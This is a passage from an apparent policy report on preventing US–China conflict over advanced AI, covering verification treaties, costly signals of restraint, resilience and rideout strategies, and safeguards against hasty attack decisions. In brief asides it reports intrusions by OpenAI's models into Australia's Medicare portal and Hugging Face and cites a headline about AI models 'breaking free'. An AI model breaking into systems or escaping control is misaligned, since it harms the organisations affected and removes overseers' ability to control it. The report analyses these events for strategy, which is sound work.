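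The other possible response is sabotage. Unlike MAIM, a treaty would set a limit that both sides had agreed on in advance, so a government could wait for inspectors to find a breach before attacking, instead of guessing how much progress was too much. But the treaty could also cause an attack if the inspectors were wrong, or if their evidence was unclear and one government had already decided what it meant.

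Inspections did not prevent the invasion of Iraq, partly because they can rarely prove that something doesn't exist. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws lessons for AI from nuclear verification and advises governments to avoid worst-case thinking. To do that, Washington and Beijing would need to agree beforehand on how large a hidden programme must be to matter and how to respond when chip counts don't add up. For example, if a shipment of 500 chips went missing, the response should be questions and a visit rather than a cyberattack.

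The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents but not on any limits. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. If AGI is as close as Brundage believes, an agreement would have to rely on counting chips, visiting data centres and protecting whistleblowers, because more sophisticated verification devices would not be ready in time. If AGI is ten years away, engineers could finish those devices, but by then a dangerous model might need so few chips that inspectors would struggle to find the people training it.

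## How can a leading state make its lead less threatening?

A state leading in AI can try to reassure its rivals without signing a treaty. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival ("trampling"), even if it became able to. American companies could keep developing AI at full speed, so the United States would give up much less than in a pause. But its rivals would have to believe that a country with overwhelming power would choose not to use it.

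### What makes a promise believable

Any leader can promise restraint, including one who secretly plans to dominate everyone else. Rivals will therefore give more weight to costly signals than to promises. Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from political science and add "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible.

| Method | When the state pays | Example |
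|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | The president publicly vows never to use AI against another country's sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The government pays for research into making AI models obey published rules |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The government commits itself to funding that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | The government puts AI chips in a foreign country that could seize them |
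| Foreclosure guarantee | It loses the option of trampling | Developers build only models that refuse to help disarm a rival |

Patell and Guest compare the costly signals in a simple game. The leading state sends a signal, and its rival then decides whether to attack before the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader decides whether to trample it. Suppose war would reduce each side's payoff by 30. An aggressive leader would gain 100 by trampling its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing.

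If breaking a public promise carries a reputational penalty of 40, the aggressive leader still gains 60 overall. It keeps the promise only if the penalty is at least 100. A penalty that large makes both kinds of leader behave the same way, though the rival still can't tell which kind it faces.

Sunk costs of any size fail to show that a leader is restrained. A restrained leader would accept a cost of up to 30 to avoid a war, but an aggressive one would accept up to 130, because avoiding the war also gives it a chance to dominate its rival. The rival therefore learns nothing from any cost that a restrained leader would accept. Installment costs have the same flaw. Reducible costs are more promising, because the leader recovers its chips only by keeping its promise, and losing them would hurt it even if nobody cared about its reputation.

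### A stronger country with a different government

A promise made today has to restrain a country that may be far more powerful when the time comes to keep it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If AI raised the gain from trampling in the example from 100 to 1,000, a penalty of 100 would no longer matter much. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries would want to punish the United States but might no longer be able to.

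The type shift problem is that a country's aims can change. In 2015 the Obama administration agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, and in 2018 the Trump administration withdrew from the deal. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 after talks with the United States and Britain. In 2011, American and allied aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea cited the case as a reason to keep its own weapons. A leader's aims may also change as domination becomes possible, and no official has ever held that much power.

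In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that trusts today's government holds back only if the chance that an aggressive government later replaces it is no greater than the rival's loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. If those losses are 100 and 500, the limit is 20%. Suppose each presidential election has a 10% chance of producing an aggressive government that then stays in power. The chance reaches 19% after two elections and 27% after three, so a rival that expected the American lead to last through three elections would attack. A penalty large enough to restrain even an aggressive government would solve this problem, but the power shift makes such a penalty hard to find.

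These figures assume the rival is sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage. If the rival is unsure, the United States can prevent an attack with much less reassurance. With the earlier assumptions of a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and a 50% chance that the United States will get it, the rival would attack only if it was more than 80% sure that the United States would use the advantage once it had it.

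China may well have such doubts. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on things other than raw capability, partly because of government policy and partly because of limits on the industry. A rival might also expect to catch up within a few years, and then American restraint would only have to last through one election instead of three. But a temporary lead gives the leader a reason to use it quickly, as in the earlier bargaining example.

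The promise also covers only a country's survival. The United States could keep it and still use its lead to demand concessions on trade or Taiwan, so a rival would still fear having to accept worse terms, which is the central fear in Fearon's model.

### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough, but that several together might be. The easiest is diplomacy. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). A president loses little by making such a statement, so it is weak evidence of American intentions.

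Regular talks can still help more than a single statement. Each new government can use them to renew the promise, which helps with the type shift problem. Officials can also learn whether their rival believes them while there is still time to offer something stronger, and they can discuss benefits both countries would share, such as AI that helps cure diseases.

The government could also ask developers to add respect for other countries' sovereignty to their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Developers could do this immediately, but users often find ways around such rules, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to ignore them. The rule would therefore be more useful for signaling restraint than for enforcing it. Developers would also have to decide how it applies to Taiwan, where the two governments disagree about whose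 sovereignty is at stake.

Other measures concern the people and institutions that would decide on an attack. A president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. The Pentagon could stop using an exemption that lets it tell only a handful of people in Congress about some of its most secret weapons programmes, at least for weapons that AI helped design. It could also declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression. But a rival might take new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that the weapons were nearly ready.

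Congress could demand a larger say in the use of force. A president who uses force without its approval must report to it within 48 hours and stop within 60 days, but administrations have found ways around the law. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities". A sudden AI-assisted attack might be over in a day, before either deadline. A 2014 bill would have required consultation only for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack by autonomous cyberweapons, which could be brief and involve no service members.

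The rules on covert action also have loopholes. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but can sometimes tell only eight leaders of Congress, or tell no one until later, when the law requires only that notice come in "a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline. This may be the most useful of their legal proposals, since covert sabotage of an AI project looks more likely than an open attack.

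### Measures that need new technology

The table shows which of Patell and Guest's proposals the United States could adopt with existing technology.

| Measure | Possible now? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks and public promises | Yes | No new technology needed |
| Restrained officials and oversight of secret weapons | Yes | No new technology needed |
| More congressional control over force and covert action | Yes | A majority in Congress |
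| Sovereignty rules for AI models | Partly | Models that reliably obey, and a way for rivals to check |
| Chips that block dangerous capabilities | No | Secure hardware, perhaps several years away |
| Chips kept abroad as a deposit | Partly | A host that both sides trust, and a way to protect the chips |
| Weapons that cannot strike first | No | Sensors and software that neither side can fool |
| Automatic penalties for a first strike | No | Reliable detection of an attack, and penalties the attacker can't avoid |

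Chips that block dangerous capabilities, such as weapons design, might still let an AI make discoveries in physics or materials science that human engineers could turn into weapons. Blocking that research as well would remove much of AI's value.

The most practical of Patell and Guest's speculative ideas is to keep a large number of American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use the chips remotely, so they could stay there indefinitely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. An aggressive American government might try to take them back by force, but it would have to do so while attacking its rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone. The number of chips held abroad would have to grow with the American economy, or it would soon become too small to matter.

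Weapons that cannot strike first, which the engineer Eric Drexler called "active shields" in 1987, would fire only after detecting an attack. They would have to make up much of a country's arsenal, because a rival would still fear the ordinary weapons. The owner might also fake an attack to unlock its weapons, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace, since it would only have to track its own location.

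An automatic penalty might cut the power to important military data centres if the United States struck first. The Iran deal had a similar penalty, under which a participant's complaint of a serious violation would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany restored the sanctions this way in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Even an automatic penalty can therefore depend on whether other states accept that a violation took place.

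### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr proposes "Resilient Equilibrium", an approach based on mutual restraint and resilience, as an alternative to MAIM, the strategy of deterring a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that looked like an attempt to subjugate others. The United States would also watch foreign AI programmes closely and keep investing in its own so that it never fell far behind.

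Resilience is the most important part. The United States would disperse, conceal and defend its AI facilities so that no one could destroy them in a first strike. It would also prepare the rest of society for AI-related disasters, for example by strengthening cybersecurity and practising how to run essential services when computer systems fail.

The strategy depends on Mazarr's view that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. An AI might transform software long before it helped much with biology, where scientists must run slow experiments. No single advance would then let one country dominate the others, and no government would face a moment when it had to attack or surrender. Mazarr accepts this could change if a single breakthrough suddenly threatened one side with defeat.

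In his February 2026 essay, Mazarr expected the first of a long series of dangerous AI incidents, possibly within months. Later events support part of his argument. The intrusions by OpenAI's models into Australia's Medicare portal and Hugging Face gave no country a lasting advantage, so they fit his picture of separate dangers that accumulate.

OpenAI's sudden jump in pretraining progress is harder to reconcile with a gradual path. The jump was in one measure of AI progress, not in military power, but it shows that a leading company can speed up without its rivals noticing. A government relying on Mazarr's strategy would most need to rule out that possibility.

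Under his proposal, each country would keep investing to avoid falling behind, but its rival may see that investment as a race for dominance. The promise not to attack might help, though only if both governments believed it.

### Riding out a rival's lead

In nuclear strategy, a state rides out an attack if it can survive the first strike and still respond. A government with missile submarines hidden at sea has less need to fire as soon as its radars show incoming missiles, because it can still retaliate if the warning is true. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy. Under it, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is for the country to avoid disaster however the race goes and to have as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it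 down.

Better defences could reduce the pressure to strike first. In the earlier bargaining example, a rival's AI would cut a state's chance of winning a war from 60% to 20%, and better defences would make that drop smaller.

| Chance of winning after the rival's advance | How sure the state must be before an attack is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than 25% |
| 30% | More than 33% |
| 40% | More than 50% |
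| 50% | Never worthwhile |

Imperfect defences can therefore still help a lot. If they keep the state's later chance of winning at 40% instead of 20%, its leader can wait for twice as much certainty before acting. These figures again assume that the rival gives up the whole prize today to keep the peace.

The example also shows that a state's fear of a rival's lead depends more on its own defences than on the rival's. American resilience makes the United States less afraid of a Chinese lead and makes an attack on American data centres less useful to China, but it does little to reduce Chinese fear of an American lead. A leading United States therefore has some reason to welcome Chinese resilience. For instance, it could warn China about dangerous flaws in software that both countries use, although this would also protect Chinese networks from American spies.

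Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a more commercial case for resilience. Like complicated industrial systems, economies that rely on AI agents will probably have accidents that no one can entirely prevent, and those accidents will reduce what a country gains from AI. The country that handles accidents best may therefore benefit most in the long run, even if it gets advanced AI later than others.

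Suppose one country gets advanced AI two years before another. Each gains 10 units of benefit a year once it has the technology, but loses some of that to accidents: 4 units a year for the first country and 2 for the second. After two years the first country is 12 units ahead. The second then gains on it by 2 units a year, draws level six years later, and moves ahead after that. A leader who believed this would have less reason to rush or to sabotage a rival, because coming second would be tolerable. But the example assumes that the first country doesn't use its two-year lead to hold the second one back.

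The blog post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts that a country without a comparable AI industry could hold out for long. It argues that nuclear weapons only provide time to build a more secure deterrent, and that a country far behind in AI won't be able to improve its defences fast enough to keep up. If so, waiting out a rival's lead would work for a country months behind but not for one many years behind. The United States and China are close enough for the strategy to make sense, at least for now.

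The leader could also give up its lead by publishing its research, as in *Plan A*, a scenario in *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026). Governments in that scenario also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". A country that could destroy its rival's computing power would have less reason to fear a sudden breakthrough. Keeping data centres vulnerable makes more sense if both governments have a treaty and inspectors to show when something has gone wrong, because a mistaken attack is a bigger danger without them.

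### What restraint gives up

Patell and Guest argue that reassuring China would serve the United States' own interest, since a war with China would be terrible even if the United States won. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of to win a nuclear war. An American official might object that reassurance would waste the useful leverage that comes from fear of American AI, but the United States would keep most of its leverage, because a promise not to destroy another country still allows trade restrictions and military alliances.

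The objection is stronger if the rival uses its fear to demand more. Once the United States had shown that it would make concessions to prevent an attack, China could threaten to attack unless it got more. Patell and Guest admit that they have no full answer and suggest looking for methods that work only for reasonable promises, such as a promise to respect sovereignty.

Rivals may also not believe the promise, especially if they hear mixed messages. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, which argues for restraint, quotes the Trump administration's National Security Strategy as claiming that AI "will decide the future of military power". A Chinese official who reads that will find it hard to believe that the United States would leave such power unused. Still, the promise doesn't have to convince everyone. A rival already close to holding back may need only a little more confidence.

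Defences can look like preparations for an attack. In 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to develop a shield against nuclear missiles, which Soviet leaders feared would let the United States strike first without suffering retaliation. Reagan offered to share the technology, but at their 1986 summit in Reykjavik the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously because the Americans would not even share dairy equipment.

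The same fear could arise over AI, because a state needs to limit the damage from retaliation before it can dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Missile defences would be the most alarming kind of resilience, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that hardened data centres might also provoke an attack. Backup power for hospitals, secure water systems and stocks of medicine would worry a rival much less, since they would not stop a nuclear missile. A government could start with those to become more resilient without frightening anyone.

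### Slowing a hasty decision at home

Even a well-defended government can act too quickly if it receives an alarming report and hasn't decided how to judge it. In Predd and colleagues' exercise about a Chinese AGI programme, the players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

Officials could settle much of this in advance by agreeing on what evidence would show that a rival had crossed a dangerous threshold. They might, for example, require test results or observed behaviour rather than just a large data centre and a manager's remark. The leader in this report's opening hypothetical would then have known that the evidence fell short. But the government would have to keep the criteria secret so that a rival couldn't stop just below the threshold, and update them often as AI changed.

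Someone without a stake in the answer should apply those criteria. In the exercise, the American company that claimed to have reached AGI was also asking for government support. *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) argues for independent oversight now that governments see advanced AI as a strategic asset. CAISI already tests American companies' models, so its staff could help judge claims like this one, but they would need intelligence officers to tell them what a foreign laboratory was doing.

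A second opinion can change whether an attack seems justified. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival has crossed the threshold, and a team of analysts raises the alarm 80% of the time if the rival has crossed it and 20% of the time if it hasn't. An alarm raises the chance to 31%, which is above the 25% limit from the bargaining example and would justify an attack. If a second, equally good team works independently and disagrees, the chance falls back to 10%. If it agrees, the chance rises to 64%. The second team helps much less if it relies on the same informant as the first.

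Planning responses in advance would also save time without encouraging haste. Smith and colleagues report that players in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents and a detailed response plan before a crisis began. A later RAND strategy, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, recommends "break-glass" plans for emergencies, better information for decision-makers and more technical expertise in government. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares current American policy to making a car faster without adding seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

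*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while members of Congress criticised its "ad-hoc" strategy. Foreign governments can't be reassured by safeguards they don't know about, and Congress can't easily check whether those safeguards would work, though it may be sensible to keep some of the details secret.

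A detailed plan can also make a crisis worse. In 1914 Germany's war plan called for a rapid attack on France through Belgium if war with Russia seemed imminent, which left its leaders little time for diplomacy once Russia began to mobilise. A plan for an AI crisis would be safer if it began with reversible steps, such as disconnecting vulnerable networks, questioning the rival government and having a second team review the evidence. Any attack should require a separate decision by the president after consulting leaders of Congress. Publishing that rule would also give rivals some evidence that the United States would not attack on the basis of one official's hurried reading of thin intelligence.
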